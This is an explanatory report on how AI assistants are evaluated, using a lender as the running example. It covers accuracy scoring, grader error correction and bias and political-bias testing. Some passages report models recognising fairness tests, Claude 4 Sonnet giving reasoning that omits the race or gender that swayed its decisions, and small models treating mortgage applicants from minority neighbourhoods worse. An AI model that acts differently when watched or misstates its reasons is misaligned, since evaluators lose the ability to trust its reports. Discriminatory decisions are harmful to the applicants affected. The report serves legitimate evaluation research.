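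The leaderboard also gives a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it failed to answer correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the best rate on the earlier leaderboard, at 1%. By the same calculation, Claude Fable 5.2 would have a rate of about 57%, though it answers far more questions correctly. A low hallucination rate is therefore not enough to recommend a model.

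Refusals can also change a score a lot. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports two scores for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% when another Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 refused. The score was 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Readers of a published score need to know how the testers handled refusals.

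### Testing Tookitaki's summaries

Tookitaki sells anti-money-laundering software to financial institutions. When the software raises an alert, its assistant FinMate writes a summary of the case for an investigator, and a chatbot answers questions about it. A wrong date or amount could lead to a wrong decision. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes how the testing firm Resaro examined the summaries and the chatbot.

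No real client data was available, so the testers created artificial alerts. This also meant that they knew which facts each summary should contain. They tested 400 summaries:

- 200 in English, with a mix of alerts involving up to two people, three or four people, and five or more
- 100 in Mandarin
- 100 based on data with deliberate errors, such as misspelled names, negative ages, badly formatted dates and categories that don't exist

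A language model extracted the key facts from each summary. Rules checked values such as amounts and dates against the known facts, and a similarity score that gives more weight to rarer words measured how closely the text matched. Resaro calculated precision and recall from these comparisons. It also sent the chatbot 300 questions, including attempts at misuse, such as requests for other customers' personal information.

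Summaries of faulty data are hard to score. If an alert gives a customer's age as −5, a summary that repeats the figure is fully grounded, but one that points out the error is more useful. Testers have to decide which they want. One lesson from the project was that an application's instructions should explain how to handle such anomalies.

The test took about 120 hours of Resaro's time and 30 of Tookitaki's, but computing cost only about 290 Singapore dollars. Creating realistic data took a lot of manual work, and Resaro had to write special programs to extract facts from replies that had no consistent structure. The published account is useful for understanding what such a test involves, but it gives no precision or recall figures, so a bank can't use it to judge how accurate FinMate is.

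### Building a representative test set

The lender could get realistic questions by drawing them at random from last year's calls and messages, taking some from every topic so that rare but serious ones are included. Questions written by staff tend to use the correct product names, whereas a customer may ask for "the thing where i stop paying for a bit".

Bean and colleagues found that 39% of benchmarks took at least some questions from whatever data was easy to get, while only 17.1% used any random sampling. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not show that a model can handle larger numbers.

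A language model can write questions from the lender's policy documents, and this also provides the reference answers. IMDA suggests this method as one option. These questions cover only what the documents contain and may repeat their wording, which makes the search step unusually easy, so the lender should mix them with real questions.

Even a carefully sampled test may not measure what its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, their rankings should agree with each other more than with those from a knowledge benchmark. But rankings from reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often agreed with each other as well as rankings within either group did. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked models quite differently.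 In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement better than a shared subject.

Weak agreement means that the lender shouldn't choose a benchmark by its label alone. It doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because two teams may reasonably define safety in different ways.

### Wrong answer keys

Answer keys contain mistakes too. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports an audit of MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations. An AI auditor checked each of 1,047 test questions five times and flagged 279 (26.6%) as probably having a wrong answer in the key. Physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven cases they reviewed, which is encouraging, but seven is a small sample. For some questions, the correct response was that no answer was available, but the original key counted that response as wrong.

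Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. With 200 questions and a threshold of 95%, eleven wrong keys are enough to fail an assistant that answers every question correctly. Such errors can also hide an assistant's faults. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up fifteen popular benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* and found that leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school maths problems. Noise in the original keys had hidden these failures.

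Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong keys in seven benchmarks by studying the answers of 114 models. Stronger models should be more likely to answer a question correctly. If they are less likely to match the key than weaker models, the key is suspect. The probability that a model matches the key is

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

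Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. A very weak model matches the key with probability $c$, and a very strong one with probability $d$. For a good question, $d$ should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each question once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once with $d$ fixed at 0, and flagged the question if $d = 0$ fitted the data better.

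GPT-5.4 judged the answer key to be wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions. It did so using assessments from several strong models, so the figure partly measures agreement among models. A much simpler method, which counted how many of the ten best models gave a different answer from the key, did nearly as well at 91.5%. The lender could similarly give several strong models its policy and test questions, then have staff recheck any question on which the models agree with each other but not with the key.

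### Leaked and overused questions

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out.

Wrong answer keys in a benchmark can help reveal when a model has been trained on leaked benchmark data or tuned too much towards that benchmark. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the keys they had identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. A model is unlikely to match so many wrong keys by chance, but this result doesn't show which of the two causes was responsible.

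Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping questions private or writing new ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model's earlier exposure to those flaws might have affected the results, so it also built a version of the test from flaws found between June and August 2026.

A benchmark can become less informative even if nobody trains on its questions. Bean and colleagues explain that developers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, and over time these techniques become specialised to it. The lender can make the same mistake with its private questions. Suppose it tries ten versions of the assistant, each of which would answer 93% of all customers' questions correctly. If the versions fail on different questions, the best of the ten will score close to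 96% on a set of 200 by luck. This is another reason to save some questions for the final test.

### Rules, people and models as graders

Rules are the best choice for checking a number, a date or a fixed refusal, but they can't judge whether a paragraph is misleading.

People can judge this, but they are slower and don't always agree. In the review by Bean and colleagues, pairs of experts answered the same questions about 46 papers. Their average agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The lender should have two employees grade some of the same replies independently and settle disagreements by checking the written policy. If they disagree often, the grading instructions probably need work.

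Human labels can also be wrong even when nobody has noticed a disagreement. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined a dataset in which people had marked the better of two replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 191 of the labels as errors. At least two of three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong, so asking another model doesn't settle whether a label is wrong either.

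Model graders can read thousands of replies, but they have several known biases:

- They may prefer longer replies.
- When comparing two replies, they may favour the one they see first.
- They may favour text from their own family of models.
- They may give the same reply a different grade on another run.

A grader's bias towards longer answers can remain in a benchmark long after the original grading. Land and Bikel found a question about business etiquette in Japan where the answer key marked a wordy answer as the better one, even though it falsely said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. They attribute this error to an automatic judge that gave higher scores to wordy answers.

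Testers can reduce some of these biases by showing each pair of replies in both orders, grading one quality at a time and using several graders. Google DeepMind averaged the grades given by models from three developers. Using several graders helps less if they all make the same mistake, for instance because none has the lender's current policy.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score. The lender could measure very well whether replies mention the three-month limit without knowing whether a worried customer would understand them.

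### Checking a grader against people

The Network advises evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The percentage of replies on which the two agree is misleading when failures are rare. If 2.4% of replies are wrong, a grader that passes every reply agrees with people 97.6% of the time without catching a single error.

Measuring the two kinds of mistakes separately is more informative. When the aim is to find failures, sensitivity is the share of bad replies that the grader fails, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. A grader that passes every reply has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. Youden's $J$ is the sum of the two minus 1, which is 0 for a grader that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

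Recent measurements of AI graders' accuracy vary widely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments in scientific reviews were similar. On 164 pairs that people had also labelled, GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested two other graders on two small models' answers to exam questions.

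| Grader | Task | Youden's $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Matching review comments | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Maths answers from Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 | 0.64 / 0.67 |
| Mistral Large | Maths answers from Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 | 0.40 / 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology answers from Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 | 0.18 / 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | Biology answers from Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 | 0.09 / 0.38 |

The same grader could be fairly good at grading maths answers and nearly useless at grading biology answers, and its quality also depended on which model had written them. The lender therefore has to check its grader on replies from the lender's own assistant.

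The lender's plan to have staff grade 100 replies will yield far too few failures to estimate the grader's sensitivity. If 2.4% of replies are wrong, those 100 will contain only two or three failures. The lender can add bad replies from earlier versions and have staff write others. Suppose it collects 100 bad replies and 200 good ones, and the grader fails 85 of the bad ones and passes 196 of the good ones. The grader's sensitivity is then 0.85 and its specificity is 0.98. The sensitivity estimate may be a little high, because deliberate errors can be easier to spot than natural ones.

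### Correcting the observed failure rate

Suppose that in a later run the grader fails 4% of the assistant's replies. Some of these are false alarms, and the grader has also missed some real failures. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the observed rate should be

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})(1-\theta)$$

The first part is the real failures that the grader catches, and the second is the good replies that it fails by mistake. Solving for $\theta$ gives

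$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.04 + 0.98 - 1}{0.85 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.02}{0.83} \approx 2.4\%$$

Out of 1,000 replies, the grader marks 40 as failures. About 20 of these are real failures and 20 are false alarms, and the grader misses about four other real failures. The formula corrects only the total number of failures, so staff still have to read the 40 replies to find out which ones really failed.

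Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and shows that uncorrected scores tend to be too high for bad systems and too low for good ones. For the lender's grader, the two kinds of mistakes cancel out at a failure rate of about 12%. Below that, the observed failure rate is too high.

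### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by Youden's $J$, so it magnifies every error when $J$ is small. If $J$ is 0.05, a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by 20 points. If $J$ is zero, the formula is undefined. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the minimum condition that the grader must do better than random guessing, but in practice the grader must do much better than that.

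When failures are rare, the corrected rate can be unreliable even if the grader is good. If the specificity of the lender's grader were 0.97, the corrected rate would be 1.2% instead of 2.4%, and at 0.99 it would be 3.6%. A sample of 200 good replies is too small to distinguish reliably between these specificities. If the grader had failed only 1% of replies, the formula would give an impossible −1.2%. Lee and colleagues cut off their margins of error at zero, but a negative estimate should also prompt the lender to recheck the specificity.

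The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the test replies as on the replies used to check it. Fiedler shows that reusing one check for two models can make the comparison less accurate than leaving the grades uncorrected. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The uncorrected grades put Gemma 11.5 or 12.7 points behind, depending on the grader. Correcting both models' grades with the same error rates put it 21.8 or 33.0 points behind, with margins of error that wrongly ruled out a tie. If the lender changes its model, it has to check the grader again.

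### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses the human grades more directly. Suppose the grader fails 4% of 5,000 replies. Staff grade a random 500 of them and fail 3%, while the grader fails 5% of the same 500. The grader's rate is two points too high on this sample, so the lender subtracts two points from 4% and estimates a true failure rate of 2%.

A refined version called PPI++ adjusts how much the grader counts:

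$$\text{estimate} = \text{staff's rate on the sample} + \lambda\,(\text{grader's rate on everything} - \text{grader's rate on the sample})$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the simple calculation above, while setting it to 0 ignores the grader and gives the staff's 3%. The software chooses the value that makes the result most precise. For a grader as good as the lender's and failures as rare, that value is about 0.5, which gives 2.5%. If the grader is useless, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human-graded sample, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes very unstable.

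Fiedler found PPI++ the most dependable of the methods tested, though it still overstated the difference between the models in biology. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it still works when failures are more common in the checking sample than in the test, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. For example, the lender's collection of 100 bad and 200 good replies can be used to estimate sensitivity and specificity, but it would be misleading in the calculation above because a third of the replies are failures. When staff can grade a random sample from the run itself, as they can here, PPI++ is the safer choice.

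It may be even simpler to use the human grades alone. Lee and colleagues compared seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. The Rogan–Gladen correction did not give a more precise result for any of them than applying the same number of human labels directly to the test. By their formula, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both to have any advantage when half the replies are wrong, and about 98% when the failure rate is 2.4%.

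The lender's grader is not that good, but it is still worth running because it checks every reply. If the assistant wrongly promises relief in two of the 5,000 replies, a random sample of 500 will miss both about four times in five.

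## How are bias tests built, and what do they detect?

An assistant can pass its accuracy test even if most of its mistakes harm one group of people. Testers look for this by comparing results across groups (parity tests) or by changing an irrelevant detail to see whether the output changes (perturbation tests). Both require the organisation to decide first which characteristics are allowed to affect a decision. For example, the lender's assistant may consider a customer's income when it recommends payment relief, but not her ethnicity.

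### Parity tests

A parity test needs cases labelled with the person's group and the correct decision. IMDA suggests reusing the accuracy test set where possible, but making sure every group has enough cases of each outcome. If only three requests from older customers deserve relief, the test can't show how often the assistant wrongly refuses such requests.

If the lender uses its staff's past decisions as the correct answers in the test, and staff were harsher on some customers, an assistant that is just as harsh on those customers will look perfectly fair. It is safer to have employees decide each case again from the written policy, without seeing names.

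Suppose the lender tests the assistant on 500 requests from customers under 65 and 500 from customers aged 65 or over. Relief is meant for people whose income has fallen, and pensions are fairly steady, so 60% of the younger customers' requests qualify and 40% of the older customers' do. Statisticians call these shares base rates. The testers count each kind of right and wrong recommendation in a table called a confusion matrix.

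| Decision | Under 65 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifies, assistant says grant (true positive, TP) | 270 | 180 |
| Qualifies, assistant says refuse (false negative, FN) | 30 | 20 |
| Doesn't qualify, assistant says grant (false positive, FP) | 20 | 30 |
| Doesn't qualify, assistant says refuse (true negative, TN) | 180 | 270 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualifying requests that the assistant would grant, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-qualifying requests that it would grant.

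$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{one group's grant rate}}{\text{reference group's grant rate}}$$

Equal opportunity means the true positive rate is the same for both groups. Here it is 270 out of 300 for younger customers and 180 out of 200 for older ones, which is 90% for both. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, and these are both 10%, so the assistant meets both standards.

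The impact ratio compares how often two groups receive a favorable decision, whether or not the decisions were right. On the same 1,000 recommendations, the assistant would grant relief to 58% of younger customers and 42% of older ones, a ratio of 0.72. It fails this test under the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses for hiring and which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a reason to investigate.

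### Why the fairness measures conflict

If $p$ is a group's base rate, its grant rate is

$$p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$$

When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the difference between their grant rates is therefore

$$(p_1 - p_2)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) = (0.6 - 0.4)(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.16$$

This is zero only if the base rates are equal, or if the assistant is as likely to grant a bad request as a good one, which would make it useless. Improving the assistant doesn't help, because a perfect one would grant 60% of the younger customers' requests and 40% of the older customers', and its impact ratio would fall to 0.67.

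Equalised odds also conflicts here with equal positive predictive value, the share of recommended grants that are correct. That share is 93% for the younger customers (270 of 290) and 86% for the older ones (180 of 210), even though the error rates are identical. When base rates differ, an assistant that meets equalised odds and grants any good requests can have equal predictive values only if it never grants a bad one.

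IMDA refers to this problem as the Impossibility Theorem of Machine Fairness, and its AI Verify toolkit offers ten parity measures. The choice depends on which mistake does more harm and whether anyone would catch it. In its hiring example, IMDA favours equal opportunity when a person reviews the recommendations, because the reviewer can still reject an unsuitable candidate. It favours equal predictive value when nobody reviews them. The lender's staff check documents before granting relief, so they are more likely to catch a wrong approval than a wrong refusal. Equal opportunity is the better main measure for the lender because it compares how often each group is wrongly refused.

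The impact ratio is still worth calculating because it can reveal unfairness in the policy itself, which changing the assistant wouldn't fix. A ratio of 0.72 might lead the lender to ask why it gives relief for a fall in income but not for a sudden rise in care costs, which affects older customers more.

### Perturbation tests

The lender may not know its customers' ethnicity, in which case it can't run a parity test by ethnicity. It can still run a perturbation test, which requires neither group labels nor known correct decisions. The tester takes a request, writes a second version that differs in one detail, sends both to the assistant and compares the recommendations.

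The detail can be the characteristic itself, such as a stated age, or a proxy that hints at it, such as a name or neighbourhood. IMDA also recommends changing details in combination, because an assistant could treat women and parents fairly but not mothers.

The simplest metric is the flip rate, the percentage of pairs in which the decision changes. If the assistant gives a score, testers can measure how much it changes. They should also compare the explanations, since a recommendation can stay the same while the stated reason for it becomes a stereotype.

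Names are easy to swap in a bias test, but they carry several signals at once. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, point out that names also suggest social class, which their test could not separate from race. People also rate some names as more foreign than others. A model might not pick up the intended signal, in which case a result showing no bias would mean little. Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each combination of race and gender, which reduces the influence of any one unusual name but doesn't help if all five suggest the same class.

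Other proxies have the same problem. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs. Some versions named Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others named Georgetown or Emory. Models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges, but a college can also suggest prestige or a region. The best evidence that race mattered is that the difference shrank when Karvonen and Marks neutralised patterns of internal activity associated with race, which they had found using a separate dataset. A lender that only rents access to a model can't run this test.

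Sometimes the two versions should get different answers. A customer who says she is deaf shouldn't be told to phone the call centre. IMDA's list of indirect cues to test includes pregnancy and caring responsibilities, but a customer on maternity leave may also have a lower income, which is relevant to relief. The lender can deal with this by stating the same income and dates in both versions and changing only the reason for the absence from work.

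### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

Perturbation and parity methods can be combined. Mind Interview, a Taiwanese startup, sells a tool that scores job candidates' interview answers. To test the tool, the firm Asenion created artificial candidates who gave identical answers but differed in gender, race or both. Asenion then compared the groups' results using the four-fifths rule, in line with guidance on a New York City law about automated hiring tools.

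The same combination can miss a real difference. Suppose the lender expands its planned name test to 1,000 relief requests. Version A of each request has a common local name, and version B has a foreign one.

| | B granted | B refused |
|---|---|---|
| **A granted** | 330 | 70 |
| **A refused** | 30 | 570 |

The assistant grants 400 requests in version A and 360 in version B. The impact ratio is 360/400 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

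McNemar's test looks only at the 100 pairs in which the decisions differ. If the name made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss, and the lender would expect a split of about 50 to 50. With $b$ pairs favouring A and $c$ favouring B, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(70-30)^2}{70+30} = 16$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance in about 5% of tests, and a value of 16 or more in fewer than 1 in 10,000, so this is strong evidence that the name affects the recommendations.

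If the lender ignored the pairing and compared 400 grants out of 1,000 with 360 out of 1,000 as two separate samples, the equivalent statistic would be only 3.4, because the 900 pairs with matching decisions would add noise without helping to answer the question. With only the 200 pairs in the lender's original plan, the same proportions would give a split of 14 to 6 and a statistic of 3.2, which is inconclusive.

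The four-fifths rule shows whether a gap is large, while McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain it. The rule can make a large gap look small when most people get a good outcome. If the assistant granted 99% of requests in version A and 95% in version B, the ratio would be 0.96, but customers with foreign names would get five times as many refusals.

McNemar's test can also give a very high value for a small gap. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious job candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, advanced only the candidate with a typically White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443. The paper used a slightly more cautious formula, which subtracts 1 from the difference between these counts before squaring it, and got a statistic of about 186. The two groups' success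 rates differed by 2.12 percentage points.

### Rerunning identical requests

In the lender example, the flip rate is 10%, five times what the test plan allows. Some of those 100 decisions would have differed even if the name had stayed the same. To find out how many, the lender sends version A of all 1,000 requests a second time.

| Decisions that differ when A is repeated | Decisions that differ between A and B | Split between A and B | Likely explanation |
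|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 70 to 30 | Most changes are random, but the name tips some close decisions towards A |
| 100 | 100 | 50 to 50 | No sign that the name matters |
| 20 | 100 | 50 to 50 | The name matters, but helps some customers and harms others |

In the second case, the assistant fails the plan's 98% threshold without any sign of bias. The lender has a consistency problem and should fix that first.

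The third case is easy to miss because the impact ratio is 1 and McNemar's statistic is 0, even though the name changes about 80 more decisions than chance does. For example, a foreign name might help customers who have lost a job and harm those whose business has failed. Only the repeated run shows that the name has an effect, and the lender then has to read the pairs to find the pattern.

Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treated each decision as fixed, but decisions can still vary at that setting. Random variation wouldn't explain a split as uneven as 953 to 443, but it, rather than the names, may have caused some of the 1,396 differing decisions.

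A repeated run can also reveal mistakes in the procedure. If the lender sends every version A on Monday and every version B on Tuesday, and its supplier updates the model overnight, any differences caused by the update will look like an effect of the name. Sending all the requests in random order avoids this.

### What audits of recent models found

The old bias towards White names seems to have disappeared from newer models in tests of this kind, and in some cases it has reversed. Of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one from 2023 and the only one that significantly favoured White names. The 13 later models, released up to April 2026, either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Results for gender were similar, with ten of 12 later models favouring women. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap for race or gender. If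 the lender changes models, the new one could favour a different group.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave each of the 12 profiles in each field 40 different names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without a correction, 36 comparisons would produce about two false alarms on average. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points, and the margin of error included zero.

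They also checked whether their test could detect bias by planting differences of known size in the triage rankings. The test measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish planted differences of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Large biases of this kind are therefore unlikely in these models, but small ones may remain.

A mortgage study had much worse results, though with small models. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 8,373 real US applications that lenders had refused. Each application was presented twice with identical finances, once with its actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and once with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest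 gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications with the actual neighbourhood and 34.0% of the same applications with the White one.

The fourth model, Mistral 7B, made almost the same decisions for both versions but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it cited an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the other version. It gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the other versions. An applicant can't correct or dispute "Other", so a test that compared only decisions would have missed this disadvantage. Another model cited the applicant's credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history.

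These results don't show that a current commercial model would do the same. The four models are small, and the prompts left out credit scores and savings, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The prompts also stated the percentage of minority residents, which is a much stronger hint than a postcode. Vohra and Ravikiran used names and mostly larger models, so the two studies' results can differ without either being wrong.

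Agarwal and colleagues also tested instructions against bias. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. For Qwen 2.5, a general instruction to be fair raised the gap from 4.1 points to 6.8. Adding such an instruction to the lender's system prompt could therefore make bias worse.

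### Stereotypes, user names and politics

Open-ended answers may be biased even when there is no decision to compare. Researchers first tested for this with sets of questions about stereotypes. The best known set is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), published in 2022. Many of its questions don't give enough information to answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the person who fits the stereotype shows bias. Developers still use BBQ, and Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on it.

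In a test closer to ordinary use, OpenAI studied in 2024 whether ChatGPT answered the same request differently depending on the user's name. It used a language model to compare the replies and reported that fewer than 1% of the name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The lender could similarly compare how its assistant explains the same loan to customers with different names.

Tests of political bias have to deal with a harder problem, because people disagree about what a neutral answer looks like. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. A model grader gives each reply a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better, based on five faults:

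- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

Scores for the GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than for OpenAI's earlier models. Angry liberal questions affected the replies more than angry conservative ones did. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias, a figure that is low partly because few conversations are about politics.

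Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs instead. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposite sides, such as asking for an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. A model grader checks whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether the model refused. Over 1,350 pairs, the scores for even-handedness were:

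| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

A model can be even-handed in this sense without balancing each reply. Two equally one-sided essays can still get full marks, and Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in only 46% of its replies. The models also ran under different conditions, since Claude, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic says such prompts can change the results appreciably.

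The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. Anthropic checked it against GPT-5, which agreed with it on 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models' grades differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded neutral and helpful but didn't do what the user asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether avoiding a task counts as bias.

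Newer Claude models have similar scores. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test no longer separates models very well because so many score close to 100%.

Human readers may judge neutrality differently from a model grader. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. The study came out before Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests, so it doesn't contradict their scores. But a test that compares two replies can't detect a slant that readers would see in both.

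### Do artificial tests predict real bias?

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) call many of these benchmarks "trick tests" because they are built to provoke bias rather than to resemble anything a user would do. For example, few people would ask a model to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths.

Lum and colleagues compared three artificial bias tests with three more realistic tasks to find out whether the artificial tests are useful. All six measured whether models associate occupations with men or women. One artificial test required the model to identify who "he" or "she" referred to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. Another measured how likely a model was to follow "accountant is" with a male or female word. The realistic tasks were writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning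 English.

Across seven models, choosing the one that scored as least biased on the artificial tests was no better than choosing at random for the realistic tasks. Results also mostly differed from one realistic task to another. So adding a realistic story to a benchmark isn't enough, and a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write biased user profiles. The study covers one kind of bias in models that are now old, but the lender would need good evidence before assuming that a BBQ score is relevant to payment relief.

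Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic detail to a hiring task can expose bias that a simpler version misses. They gave models CVs with different names and told them not to discriminate. In a simple setting, the bias was close to zero. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11% in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6–9%. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

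Reading a single explanation from a model is unlikely to reveal bias, because each one sounds sensible by itself. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's race or gender changed, and never mentioned either in its reasoning. The mortgage study found differences in the reasons by comparing them across thousands of pairs.

These findings limit what can be concluded from the more reassuring results. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, similar to the simple setting in which Karvonen and Marks also found little bias, and a longer, more realistic prompt might have changed the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job advert could reverse the direction of bias. Inclusive language led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit put non-White candidates at a disadvantage.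 An instruction to "be compassionate" or "limit losses" in the lender's system prompt might have a similar effect, so the lender should test with its real instructions.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications side by side, identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test about 89% of the time. But they also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. Either way, the comparison doesn't show how the models treat real applicants, who are never identical. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings only by giving the candidates different qualifications and balancing those qualifications across races over many groups.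 The lender can avoid the problem by sending each version separately, mixed in with ordinary requests.

In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations object that the draft doesn't explain how to test for discrimination. They want evaluators in fields such as lending and housing to check both whether identical people are treated differently and whether outcomes differ between groups. They also want NIST to support public benchmarks for these fields.

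A public lending benchmark would help the lender compare models, but it probably couldn't replace test pairs based on the lender's own customers' requests, because Lum's realistic tasks gave conflicting results. The lender would also need people to read some of the results. When NFHA tested how language models recommend houses to buyers, its staff found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed.

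## How is a suite of adversarial prompts built and scored?

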